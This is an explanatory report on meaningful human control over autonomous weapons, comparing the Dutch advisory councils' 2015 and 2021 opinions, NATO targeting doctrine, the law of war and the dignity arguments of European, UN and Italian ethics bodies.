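# Meaningful human control over autonomous weapons: what national ethics councils require and how military doctrine compares

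## Human control over weapons: the terms, the law and the advisers

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces have used simple versions for decades, such as landmines and the guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. Better sensors and software now let these weapons operate across larger areas and against more kinds of target, and since the early 2010s governments have argued over how much control people must keep. Much of the argument is about "meaningful human control", the demand that people know enough about a weapon, and have enough influence over it, to decide on each attack and answer for it. Ethics councils and other advisory bodies have told governments what they think this requires, and military doctrine only partly overlaps with their advice.

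### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The usual definition of an autonomous weapon is based on two "critical functions", selecting a target and applying force to it. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes how a weapon performs both. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure heat, shape, movement or radar signals, and its software or fuse compares the readings with a "target profile" (a generalised description of, say, a type of military vehicle). A match triggers the strike. The person who activated the weapon cannot know in advance exactly what it will hit, when or where. None of this requires artificial intelligence, and a landmine meets the definition.

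Under the ICRC's definition, a remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, because its crew picks the target and fires. The definition also excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves and missiles that home in on a target someone has already chosen. The ICRC leaves out decision-support systems, the software that helps people choose targets, although they too raise doubts about human control.

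Fixed automatic defences are harder to separate. Once switched on, the American Phalanx gun and the German MANTIS system can detect, classify and shoot down small, fast projectiles on their own. At least in that mode, their critical functions make them autonomous weapons, and the ICRC counts them as such. They differ in how armed forces use them: against missiles and other projectiles, mostly in places without civilians, and almost always with an operator who can break off the attack. Grünwald and Kehl (2020), in *Autonome Waffensysteme*, a report for the German parliament's office of technology assessment, point out that the same system can be defensive in one operation and offensive in another. A treaty could therefore hardly exempt "defensive" weapons by describing their technology.

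Grünwald and Kehl used a narrower definition, under which an autonomous weapon can respond purposefully to unforeseen events in a complex, changing environment. They judged that no such weapon existed in 2020. Yet the Israeli Harpy, developed in the 1990s, easily meets the broader definition, based on critical functions. It is a loitering munition, a drone that waits over an area until it finds a target, in this case a source of radar signals, and destroys itself in hitting it. The definition therefore determines whether autonomous weapons are a future technology or one that armies have had for thirty years, and states tend to consider what a treaty might forbid them when they choose one.

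The US Department of Defense issued the first official definition in 2012. It is the wide one, which includes weapons that a human supervisor can override. But the department also created a "semi-autonomous" class for weapons that attack only targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Grünwald and Kehl find this distinction unconvincing. A semi-autonomous weapon could have every technical ability it needs to work alone, and the department did not define "selecting" or say who counts as an operator. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) lists the Bullfrog as an autonomous weapon. The US Marine Corps selected this system, which tracks drones and aims firearms at them automatically, in July 2026. If a marine still has to pick the drone and fire, however, the Bullfrog falls outside the department's definition.

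### Where people decide

Firing comes late in a long series of decisions that armed forces call the targeting process. It runs from setting aims and rules, through choosing targets and weapons, to the attack and its assessment. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes NATO's six-phase version, drawing on NATO doctrine and conversations with more than fifty practitioners. In practice, the phases overlap and repeat.

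The North Atlantic Council, the political body on which every member state sits, first decides whether to intervene, sets aims and restrictions, and approves broad sets of targets such as air defences or supply depots. In phase 1 the commander of the joint force turns this guidance into military tasks. The rules of engagement, which define when and against whom soldiers may use force, are also part of this broad guidance. In phase 2 staff work down from types of target to individual ones. They analyse the enemy's systems, check the intelligence, test each candidate against the law and the rules of engagement, and present the results to the commander, who approves, rejects or postpones each target with legal and political advisers present. In phase 3 they match weapons to targets and estimate the harm to civilians. The commander gives final approval in phase 4 and assigns the targets to units.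 A unit plans and carries out the mission in phase 5, and phase 6 is an assessment of whether the attack was effective and lawful.

The remaining choices, about area, duration, launch and abort, fall mainly in phase 5. For a guided bomb aimed at a particular building, choosing the target also settles the place and time. With an autonomous weapon, somebody has to set the area it may search and the time it must stop, because nobody will choose anything between activation and strike. Launch is the last decision that a person is certain to make, since aborting is possible only if somebody is watching and the signal gets through.

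Ekelhof thinks the debate about control has focused too much on the weapon and too little on the decisions made before its use. Target selection is supposedly a critical function of the machine, but it happens largely in phase 2, and she cites an estimate that intelligence staff do some 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, concluded from the same material that weapons that perform targeting tasks without direct human input may be lawful in many situations, as long as people still decide when and how to use them. Ekelhof is more guarded. She thinks autonomous technology in the earlier phases could give people a better picture of the battlefield, but that if they use it carelessly there, they could also lose control long before anyone launches a weapon.

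### In, on and out of the loop

Most discussions sort weapons more simply, by whether a person approves each attack ("in the loop"), can stop it ("on the loop") or can do neither ("out of the loop"). The loop is the military decision cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.

The labels spread because they are easy to grasp, but they become unclear when selecting a target and deciding to attack are separate steps. The roboticist Noel Sharkey distinguishes five arrangements, which Grünwald and Kehl reproduce. A person may do both; the machine may propose targets from which a person chooses; the machine may choose a target that a person must approve; the machine may choose a target and attack unless a person objects; or the machine may do both on its own. Grünwald and Kehl classify required approval as "on the loop", but anyone who takes "in the loop" to mean that a person approves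 each attack would classify it as "in the loop".

A worse problem is that the labels describe a person's position but not what that person knows, how much time there is, or whether refusing is a real option. An operator who has watched a building for two days and one who confirms a new target every few seconds from a blurred thermal image are both in the loop. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* describes this risk in Ukraine, where human approval can become a formality when there are more targets than any operator can review. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, adds to the risk. Villar (2026), in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, also doubts that the mere presence of an authorising human is the central safeguard. The labels can also understate human control. A commander who sends a weapon against a known type of warship, in an empty stretch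 of sea and for ten minutes, is out of the loop after launch but may still have had firm control over what would happen.

People use machines to help them set war aims, plan missions, preselect targets and choose munitions. Those who promise to keep "a human in the loop" rarely specify which of these decisions the promise covers.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate through *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy by Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on weapons control. A minister had just told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described an unmanned aircraft that fires on the basis of its own sensors as "only a small technical step" away, and as lawful if the system could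 be shown to assess the legal principles properly. Article 36 answered that a human sets some mission parameters for even a fully autonomous weapon, so setting parameters cannot be enough. This is a good point, and it also bears on Roorda's argument, because if any earlier human decision counted as control, no weapon could ever lack it.

Article 36 therefore asked for meaningful human control "over individual attacks" and named three requirements. Operators and planners must have adequate information about the target area, why a target was suggested, the aims of the mission and the weapon's effects. A person must start the attack through a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Amoroso and Tamburrini note in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that others had mentioned human control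 before, but they credit Article 36 with making it central to the debate. In November 2013 the organisation put the idea as a question to delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva.

By the time Article 36 (2016) wrote a background paper for the same forum, the list had changed somewhat. Most later versions share its main elements:

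- Understanding the system. The technology should be predictable and reliable, and its users should know which objects will match its target profile, including objects they do not want to hit.
- Knowing the context, above all whether civilians are present. In environments of equal complexity, a larger area and a longer running time always mean less control, because people and vehicles come and go.
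- Being able to intervene. The 2013 paper had asked only for a positive action at the start. The later paper adds that a weapon which runs for a long time may also need some means of stopping it.
- Being answerable. This covers the commander and also the people who build and maintain the weapon and supply the information. It is meant to prevent a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible because a machine's behaviour caused it.

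Critics of the phrase "meaningful human control" mainly object that it is vague. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), some people take it to mean a hand on the trigger, and others take it to mean control shared among everyone who develops and deploys the weapon. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), observes that many speakers omit "over individual attacks" and leave it unclear whether they mean control over the attack, the weapon or its critical functions. Article 36 accepts that the phrase is vague but denies that this is a fault. It argues that "appropriate" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states agreed on the content, and that "meaningful" is there to show that they still have to do so.

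Military critics object to what meaningful human control would require. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* argues that the law already requires commanders to have the relevant information, and that requiring a positive human action before each attack would sacrifice the speed for which armed forces want autonomy. The United States rejects the phrase for a related reason. It holds that less human involvement sometimes makes a weapon more precise, and prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment". A better definition would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about how armed forces should fight.

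### What the law of war requires

International humanitarian law, the law governing the conduct of war, has no general rule on autonomous weapons. Three of its duties matter most here.

Distinction means that forces may attack only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. They must also spare soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. A tank or warship is always a military objective by its nature, but a utility truck carrying troops to the front is one only while it does so. A target profile that matches that truck may also match trucks carrying fleeing families. People are harder to distinguish, because a soldier laying down a rifle and one about to shoulder it may look much alike to a sensor, and states do not all interpret a white flag the same way.

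Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The commander has to weigh the two before the attack, but both depend on where and when the strike will fall, which the user of an autonomous weapon does not know. The duty of precautions, in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must verify the target, choose means that spare civilians, and cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

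The ICRC concludes from these duties that a commander must judge every possible strike in advance, across the whole area and period in which the weapon operates, and that only tight limits make this possible. It treats each strike on a selected target as an attack that begins at activation, but acknowledges that lawyers disagree. On this reading, a commander can assess several strikes together. Article 36 accepts that one attack may include several targets but insists on a fresh human judgement before the next attack. It fears that the meaning of "an attack" will otherwise expand until one approval covers a whole operation.

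The ICRC also proposes a treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those aimed at people, and restrict the rest to targets that are military by nature. The unpredictable weapons are the only ones it argues are already illegal, on the grounds that using a weapon whose effects nobody can foresee is indiscriminate.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also obliges states to review new weapons and determine whether the law would prohibit their use in some or all circumstances. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much protection this gives. Britain does not publish its reviews, as the campaign organisation Article 36, named after the provision, complained in 2013. At that time, Britain had also not defined the human involvement a weapon would need to pass.

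### Who advises governments

The law thus leaves much open, and Marxsen (2026) writes in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg* that the outlines of the required control still need to be defined. Several kinds of body have tried to define them. They differ in what they may advise on, who appoints them and how independent they are of the ministry that buys the weapons.

| Kind of body | Example | Mandate | Appointment | Independence |
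|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ethics council | German Ethics Council | Ethical questions raised by science and technology, for parliament, government and the public | The president of the Bundestag appoints members whom parliament and government propose | A statute protects it, and it can choose its own subjects |
| Ethics committee of a defence ministry | French Defence Ethics Committee | Ethical questions of military technology and the military profession, for the minister | The minister | It advises the minister who appoints it |
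| Foreign-policy advisory council | Dutch Advisory Council on International Affairs | Foreign policy, defence and human rights, for government and parliament | The government | A statute protects it, and it can advise unasked |
| Ethics council for state investment | Norwegian Council on Ethics | Companies that the state pension fund should exclude or watch | The finance ministry | It reaches its own assessments within guidelines that the ministry sets |

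A defence ministry's committee is close to the people who write doctrine and can expect them to read its advice, but it depends on the minister it advises for its existence. A general ethics council has more freedom but usually less military knowledge. Unlike the others, the Norwegian council judges companies rather than weapons policy. The office for which Grünwald and Kehl wrote assesses technology for the Bundestag and sets out options, so it fits none of the four types.

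None of these bodies can bind a government, so ministers may adopt all, some or none of their advice. Even the Norwegian council only makes recommendations, and the central bank, which manages the fund, decides whether to sell the shares.

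## The Netherlands, 2015 to 2022: control before launch

In April 2015 the Dutch defence and foreign ministers turned to two advisory bodies, the Advisory Committee on Public International Law (CAVV) and the broader Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV). The ministers wanted to know what meaningful human control should mean, and what the two bodies thought of calls for a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons. The government had told parliament in 2013 that its armed forces were not developing such weapons and had no plans to. The two bodies answered through a joint committee led by a retired lieutenant general, and their report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems: The Need for Meaningful Human Control*, appeared in October 2015. Its central claim is that people can control a weapon they can no longer stop, provided they decide carefully enough before they launch it.

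### A weapon nobody can call back

The councils define an autonomous weapon as one that "selects and engages targets matching certain predefined criteria" without human intervention, after a person has decided to deploy it knowing that nobody can stop an attack once launched.

This last condition makes the definition narrower than the usual one, which is based on critical functions. The Dutch navy's Goalkeeper, a gun like the Phalanx, can select and attack targets by itself, and so can the Patriot air-defence system. Neither counts as autonomous here, because an operator supervises it and can switch it off. The councils admit that the operator may be too slow to prevent a wrong engagement and may only be able to prevent the next one. The definition therefore covers only a small class of weapons. The councils' main example is the Harpy, the loitering munition that seeks out radars.

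The councils use "fully autonomous" only for a weapon that makes or learns its own rules and attacks targets nobody has programmed. At the extreme, it would set the military objective and choose the time and place. They thought such a weapon was unlikely to exist for decades and could not see why any state would want one. So in 2015 they accepted autonomous weapons on conditions and objected only to fully autonomous ones.

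### The wider loop

Their case for accepting autonomous weapons depends on which decisions the word "loop" covers. The narrow loop contains only the two critical functions, which the weapon performs alone. The wider loop is the whole targeting process. The councils took its six steps from Roorda's account of NATO procedure, and Ekelhof, then a doctoral student, attended the committee's meetings as an observer. Once political leaders and commanders have set the aims and the rules of engagement, people control an autonomous weapon roughly as follows:

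1. Staff decide which type of target the weapon may attack, such as tanks or radar stations, and somebody programs the criteria.
2. Planners limit the area and the running time.
3. The commander judges whether this weapon, with these criteria and limits, will stay within the law. That requires knowing how likely the sensors are to misread a signal, whether the criteria leave room for false targets, and whether civilians are present.
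4. The commander orders the deployment and a soldier activates the weapon. From then on it only applies choices that people have already made.

The councils conclude that people, not the weapon, still decide to use force, but that they do so when they deploy the weapon rather than when it strikes a particular target.

The councils deny that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap. They say responsibility shifts to the commander who deploys the weapon and possibly to the soldier who activates it. A commander who uses the weapon in a kind of situation it was not designed for, or gives it to badly trained operators, may knowingly accept a substantial risk of war crimes, which Dutch criminal law treats as recklessness. The councils concede that an international prosecution might fail where a national one would succeed, because on the prevailing reading of its statute, the International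 Criminal Court cannot convict for recklessness alone.

Article 36's objection to counting any earlier decision as control applies here too. The councils partly answer it by holding that an operator who presses a button when it lights up, with no other information, has no meaningful control. They adopt three conditions from Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank: operators make informed and conscious decisions, they know enough to keep the attack lawful, and the weapon is realistically tested and its operators trained. These conditions resemble Article 36's requirements, but Article 36 applies them to each individual attack. The councils assess the targeting process as a whole, so one careful judgement at the start can cover everything the weapon does until it stops.

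If commanders apply these conditions strictly, they will often be unable to use the weapon. The councils expected responsible use in only a limited number of situations, mainly on the high seas, under water, in the air or in sparsely populated areas. A weapon that recognises vehicles by their heat and shape may be acceptable in a desert, but in a town it might hit a school bus. The councils also did not expect weapons to make the difficult legal judgements. They wrote that no weapon in the foreseeable future would be able to tell a civilian taking part in the fighting from one firing into the air at a wedding. They also thought it unlikely, at least in most situations, that a weapon could weigh military advantage against civilian harm within ten years. People therefore have to make these judgements before launch.

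### Why the councils rejected a moratorium

In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called on states to stop testing, producing and using lethal autonomous robots until they agreed on a framework for them. The councils thought a moratorium neither useful nor feasible.

The councils saw little use in it because people would remain in the wider loop for at least ten years and probably for decades. Autonomous weapons as a class do not fall under any existing prohibition, such as the one on weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. States could examine each new weapon in the legal review they must already carry out. The councils also wanted research to continue, since governments would need to understand the technology to regulate it.

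A moratorium would be hard to enforce because civilian companies develop much of the technology, and the same software can steer a car or a weapon. Inspectors can look for plutonium, but they would struggle to show that a piece of code is part of a weapon. States had not agreed on definitions, so the councils asked what a moratorium would cover. Only five states (Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan) had supported a moratorium or a ban at that year's CCW meeting.

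These objections are not equally strong. The councils were right that a ban lacked support. The difficulty of inspection is a serious objection to a ban on development, but less so to a ban on use, which would not require searching software companies. The question of what to ban is an odd objection, since the report's first chapter defines both autonomous and fully autonomous weapons. The councils left room to change their position if artificial intelligence advanced faster than they expected, and asked the government to review the advice after five years.

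PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, replied that a machine must not decide over life and death even if it could obey the law of war. The councils thought human dignity raised no serious problem as long as people kept meaningful control, because a person still intends the killing even if the weapon picks the target. The two sides disagree about whether the person who launches the weapon has made the decision to kill, as the councils hold, or has handed it to a machine, as PAX holds.

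### When the situation changes after launch

At launch, a commander can only take account of what they know or expect at that time. If a commander sends a weapon against armoured vehicles on an empty road, and a column of refugees in trucks reaches the road an hour later, every decision in the wider loop may have been reasonable and the attack would still be wrong. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns for a ban, had made this point to the CCW in 2014, arguing that commanders must be able to notice and react to changes after planning an attack, and must have a means of aborting the attack quickly.

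The councils answer that people have used weapons without a perfect live picture of the target since the invention of the catapult, and that only modern weapons can be redirected or called off in flight. This is true, but a catapult is a poor comparison for a loitering munition. A catapult's stone lands within seconds, near where the crew aimed it, while a loitering munition can search for hours and may hit something that was not in the area at launch.

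They give a better answer in their chapter on accountability, where they argue that the time between activation and attack is itself a reason for restraint. A commander who ignored it cannot claim afterwards that the consequences were unforeseeable. On this view, the commander has to judge how the situation might change as well as how it looks at launch, and the launch is unlawful if refugees could plausibly reach the road while the weapon is running.

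This seems right, but if it is, much of the objection holds. A commander cannot cancel an unlawful attack by a weapon that by definition cannot be stopped, so the only way to comply with the duty to cancel is to use the weapon where the need to do so is very unlikely to arise. Using it for ten minutes in an empty stretch of sea would qualify, but using it on most land battlefields would not.

### Tracking and tracing

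The committee had consulted Jeroen van den Hoven, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, among other experts. The councils borrowed from him and his colleagues the idea of "morally responsible engineering", in which designers should settle in advance who will be responsible for what. Three years later, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) set out a fuller theory. It draws on the philosophy of free will, in particular the idea that people control what they do when their actions respond to reasons in the right way. The theory extends this idea to machines and the people around them, and sets two conditions.

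The first is tracking, which means the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. The second is tracing, which means the system's actions must always be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who understands both what the system can do and that others may hold them responsible.

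A commander might launch a loitering munition that homes in on air-defence radars. The commander wants to destroy a radar because it guides missiles against friendly aircraft, but also wants to spare civilians. After the launch, the enemy moves the radar into a hospital courtyard. The munition responds to the radar signal, and therefore to the commander's reason for attacking, but not to the hospital. It attacks even though the commander would now hold back, so tracking fails. Tracing may still succeed if the commander knew that the munition reacts only to radar signals. If the staff had only said that it "finds air defences", someone would have signed the order but perhaps nobody would have understood the weapon, and tracing would fail too.

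The wider loop does well on tracing. Informed commanders, realistic tests and trained operators make it more likely that somebody understood the weapon and can answer for it. The councils also discuss fitting weapons with recorders so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. The loop does much worse on tracking, because the weapon responds only to reasons that people have expressed as target criteria, an area and a time limit, and nobody can update these after launch. Strict limits can make up for this if they exclude every change that would matter, as on the empty sea, but they could not have done so for the mobile radar.

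However, tracking does not require a person who can intervene. A munition that recognised the hospital and broke off by itself would follow the commander's reasons better than an operator who approved the strike from a blurred image. The theory therefore counts against the catapult argument but does not imply that every weapon needs an abort button. In 2015 the councils doubted that anyone could build such a munition.

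The theory is also hard to apply. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, sees an ambiguity in current accounts of this kind of control and tries to remove it so that designers can use the theory. The relevant reasons are fairly clear in the hospital case, but much less so when two competent officers disagree about how many civilian deaths would be acceptable in an attack on a radar.

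### The 2021 opinion: a ban and more investment

In June 2020 the government asked for the review that the councils had recommended. AIV's *Advisory request Autonomous weapon systems* (2020) gives as reasons rapid advances in robotics and artificial intelligence and new insights from international talks. AIV and CAVV's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2021) followed in December 2021 with a new subtitle, *The Importance of Regulation and Investment*.

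| | 2015 opinion | 2021 opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous weapons | Nobody should use them, but they are decades away | An explicit ban on development and use, in a new protocol to the CCW |
| Weapons under human control | "Autonomous"; existing law is enough | "Semi-autonomous"; more detailed rules, and more investment |
| Where people exercise control | Mainly in the targeting process, with support from design and testing | At every stage from design and purchase to use |
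| Harm for which no individual is liable | No gap for at least ten years | Quite possible; states might pay regardless of fault |
| Moratorium | No | No |

The councils said that the law had not changed since 2015, but that more states were building autonomous weapons and spending more on them. The United States, China and Russia were investing heavily, and Israel, Turkey and South Korea were also developing them. The councils feared that some states and armed groups might abuse the weapons, and expected private companies to set the standards if governments did not. The councils also thought the CCW's eleven guiding principles of 2019 were too broad to serve as rules.

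There was also political pressure. In a 2019 motion, the Dutch parliament condemned autonomous weapons and called for a treaty on potential new weapons of mass destruction. In May 2021 Salima Belhaj, a member of parliament, proposed a ban on autonomous weapons, and the ICRC called for a ban on unpredictable ones. The councils agreed with the ICRC that a weapon's effects must be predictable, but disagreed that autonomous weapons should never be aimed at people. They would allow semi-autonomous weapons to attack combatants where the risk to civilians is minimal.

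They also saw the arms race as a reason to acquire semi-autonomous weapons. They argued that an incoming hypersonic missile leaves a person no time to react, and that the Netherlands needed effective armed forces. They recommended developing these weapons with allies while working for rules on their use.

The 2021 opinion is much more specific about control. It drops the labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" as unhelpful and uses the five-level scale that Sharkey devised and Amoroso and Tamburrini developed further. The councils hold that the more autonomous a weapon is, the earlier people must exercise control, and that no single person should carry all of it. They say buyers should write requirements into contracts, for example to reduce automation bias. Politicians should decide before a mission whether to restrict a weapon to the sea or to areas away from cities, and whether it may attack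 people. The government already informs parliament by letter when it sends troops abroad, and the councils want these letters to cover autonomous weapons.

The councils' criteria for acceptable use partly answer the objection about changed situations. Far-reaching autonomy is acceptable only for a short time and in a small area. Designers should make the weapon shut itself down if it malfunctions, or if it runs for longer or over a wider area than planned. Operators should be able to watch it from a distance and intervene, especially when it may use lethal force. But the councils also kept the 2015 definition of an autonomous weapon, in which nobody can stop an attack after launch, so a weapon that let operators intervene in this way would hardly count as one.

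The councils are less clear about what they want to ban. In some passages it is a weapon that teaches itself rules and attacks without any human involvement, much as in 2015. But in the summary they describe fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage specific targets without human involvement. In 2015 they had used almost the same words for merely autonomous weapons, with the qualification that humans were absent only from the narrow loop. The five-level scale has the same problem. Its top level, which the councils call unlawful, covers any weapon that selects and attacks targets after activation without further human involvement. The Harpy fits that description, as it did their 2015 definition of an autonomous weapon, yet they list it as semi-autonomous and therefore potentially lawful.

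A government that followed the advice would have to choose between these readings. If the ban covers only self-learning weapons that operate outside the whole targeting process, it forbids something the councils had thought no state would want. A ban on all weapons at the top level of autonomy would forbid some that have existed since the 1990s, even when humans remain in the wider loop.

The councils became less confident about responsibility. They now accept that even if everyone involved does their job properly, the weapon may still cause harm for which no individual is liable. They propose considering strict liability, under which a state would answer for harm from technical failures even if it had taken all reasonable care. Strict liability would not cover lawful attacks on military targets, and introducing it would require a new treaty. Victims might then receive compensation, but this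 would not meet the tracing requirement that there be a person who understood the weapon.

They still opposed a moratorium, because too few states supported one and because stopping civilian research is difficult. In 2015 they had cited the same practical problems as reasons against a ban. Now they recommended a ban on both development and use, but did not explain why these problems would be any smaller for a ban than for a moratorium.

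### The cabinet's response

After the first opinion, the Dutch government took part in the CCW talks but did not join the states that wanted a ban. It commissioned the review after five years, and by 2021 it was publishing the recommendations of the committee that reviews new weapons, a practice the councils praised as a good example to other states.

The cabinet answered the second opinion on 17 June 2022 in a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, which also appeared in English as AIV's *Government response to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022). The letter groups states by how much they want to restrict autonomous weapons. One group wants to prohibit some, such as fully autonomous ones, and attach obligations to the rest, which is close to what the councils had recommended. Another wants to ban a large number of them. According to the letter, the Netherlands had "long"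 belonged to a more hesitant group, which implies that it had moved.

The cabinet was less sure than the councils about the terminology. It pointed out that states had not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon or on where partial autonomy ends and full autonomy begins. It also rejected the councils' claim that "lethal autonomous weapon system" is the international term for a fully autonomous lethal weapon, since other states do not necessarily use it that way. This is a serious problem for the councils' advice, which was to ban fully autonomous weapons and invest in partially autonomous ones.

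The councils had hoped for a new protocol to the CCW. According to the letter to the Tweede Kamer, participants in the talks had several times suggested a political declaration or a code of conduct instead, and the outcome was still uncertain. Because the CCW decides by consensus, some states and campaign groups wanted to move to another forum, as supporters of the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions had done. The cabinet preferred to stay. Many states, including the major military powers, had little interest in a separate process, and the cabinet doubted that a treaty without them would have much effect.

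## Human dignity: European, UN, Italian and Norwegian ethics bodies from 2017

Human dignity was a minor matter for the Dutch councils. From 2017, several other ethics bodies gave more weight to it and to the related idea that only people can bear moral responsibility. These bodies wrote much less about weapons than the Dutch councils did and hardly discussed the targeting process. Better sensors and tighter limits do not answer their objection to autonomous weapons, because it applies even to a machine that always picks the right target.

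### What the bodies asked for

In July 2017, Italy's national committees for bioethics and for biosafety completed a joint opinion on robotics, *Sviluppi della robotica e della roboetica* (Comitato Nazionale di Bioetica, 2017). Most of it concerns work, medicine and care, but one chapter covers military, police and surveillance robots. The committees saw some advantages in military robots because they keep soldiers out of danger, do not tire, and feel neither fear nor compassion. Counting the lack of compassion as an advantage is odd, and a few pages later the committees worry that robots will take indifference to death to its extreme.

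The committees considered responsibility the main ethical problem. They wrote that a robot can be "responsive" but never "responsible", and that a mechanical reaction is not a moral decision, however complex it is. To punish a war crime, investigators have to reconstruct the chain of command, and the committees worried that this becomes harder as the robot does more by itself. A programmer whose job was to make it react as fast as possible and an officer who switched it on could each blame the other. The committees insisted that this must not reduce the responsibility of anyone involved, from the designers to the last operator, but they did not explain how a court should divide it.

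The committees called for an additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions to "regulate and limit" autonomous weapons. They knew that five states wanted a complete ban but did not join that call. For police work, they would accept automated systems capable of killing, in exceptional situations and with prior approval from a judicial authority. This category includes drones under human control, so the committees may not have had autonomous weapons in mind, but they did not exclude them.

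Two months later, COMEST, UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science and technology, went further and recommended a complete ban on developing and using autonomous weapons, according to British Pugwash's *Report of COMEST on Robotics Ethics*. Pugwash, an organisation of scientists concerned with disarmament, is an interested party, since its president sits on COMEST by right and the work began as a Pugwash initiative.

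The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies advises the president of the European Commission. The rapporteur for its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and 'Autonomous' Systems* (2018) was Jeroen van den Hoven, the philosopher whose work the Dutch councils had used. The group puts "autonomous" in quotation marks throughout because it thinks the word does not fit machines. It sees autonomy as the human capacity to choose one's own rules and goals and to act on reasons, which is close to what the German Ethics Council later wrote about authorship.

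The group draws two conclusions that matter for weapons: that "moral responsibility, in whatever sense, cannot be allocated or shifted to 'autonomous' technology", and that managing people "in the way we manage and decide about objects or data" violates their dignity. Meaningful human control therefore means that humans, not computers, "should ultimately remain in control, and thus be morally responsible".

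The word "ultimately" is vague enough that the Dutch councils could have accepted the sentence, because in their view the commander who launches the weapon is ultimately in control. In a more demanding passage about autonomous technology in general, the group wants systems to be transparent and predictable enough for users to intervene or shut them down when they think morality requires it. If applied to weapons, this requirement would rule out the kind that the Dutch councils accepted, which nobody can stop after launch. But the group does not apply it to weapons. It asks only that the debate turn to what meaningful human control is and how to bring it about.

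It also raises the question of whether people will become "moral crumple zones", inserted into a system only to absorb the blame. The Dutch councils had largely passed over this question. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. An operator with two seconds to approve a target would be in this position, as would a commander who signs for a weapon that nobody has properly explained. Naming a responsible person in advance achieves little unless that person can influence what happens.

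The group's account of the diplomacy is less reliable. It writes that a majority of the parties to the CCW had endorsed the principle that states should prohibit weapons without meaningful human control. This is hard to reconcile with the Dutch councils' 2015 count of only five states supporting a moratorium or a ban.

In November 2021 all 193 member states of UNESCO adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Its relevant sentence, as quoted by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, is that "as a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems". No other text in this debate has so many states behind it, but its wording is weak. "As a rule" allows unspecified exceptions. "Life and death decisions" could just as well refer to a hospital choosing who gets a ventilator. A commander who sets the target profile could also deny having ceded the decision. Angshuman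 Kaushik, who summarised the Recommendation for the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, thought the sentence "probably" referred to warfare but needed clarification. The member states agreed to much less than the prohibition their own commission had recommended four years earlier.

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2022), a body of national parliamentarians rather than an ethics council, made similar moral arguments in a provisional report. It argues that machines are not moral agents, and that some decisions about weapons need moral as well as legal judgement. It adds that people may have to intervene while a weapon is operating, to make up for mistakes made in its development or at activation. The Assembly's legal conclusion is stronger than any the ethics bodies reached. It holds in its summary that fully autonomous weapons without meaningful human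 control "can never comply" with humanitarian and human rights law, so existing law already prohibits them. For partly autonomous weapons, it wants a new legal framework, eventually a binding one. The ICRC argues only that unpredictable autonomous weapons are already illegal.

None of these texts commits the national ethics councils of other European countries, such as Austria, Switzerland, Denmark or Greece.

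### The argument from dignity

The European Group defines human dignity as the recognition that human beings are inherently worthy of respect. The argument against autonomous weapons goes from there to a conclusion about killing:

1. Nobody may kill a person, even in war, without a judgement that this person may be killed.
2. Making that judgement involves seeing the target as a person whose life counts, and only a moral agent can do this.
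3. A machine is not a moral agent. It compares sensor readings with a target profile.
4. So when an autonomous weapon selects a person and attacks, nobody has made the judgement.
5. To kill someone without it is to treat them as an object, which violates their dignity.

The bodies supply only parts of this argument. The Parliamentary Assembly's report supports the second and third steps, and the European Group's remark about objects and data supports the fifth. On the third step, the Italian committees write that, for a robot, pursuing an enemy means registering an electrical impulse, decoding an image and linking a gesture to a target. They ask how anyone could program a robot to tell a child from an adult or aggression from surrender, and whether a life should depend on the result.

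Christof Heyns developed the argument most fully in his 2013 report as UN rapporteur, which proposed the moratorium that the Dutch councils had rejected. He started from the right not to be killed arbitrarily. He thought that a decision to kill should involve actual deliberation, in which somebody considers whether there is another way out. A machine that applies criteria fixed in advance does not deliberate, and the people it aims at become mere targets. They also lose any chance to appeal to the humanity of whoever is about to kill them. That appeal usually fails in war, but soldiers do sometimes spare an enemy whom the law would let them shoot.

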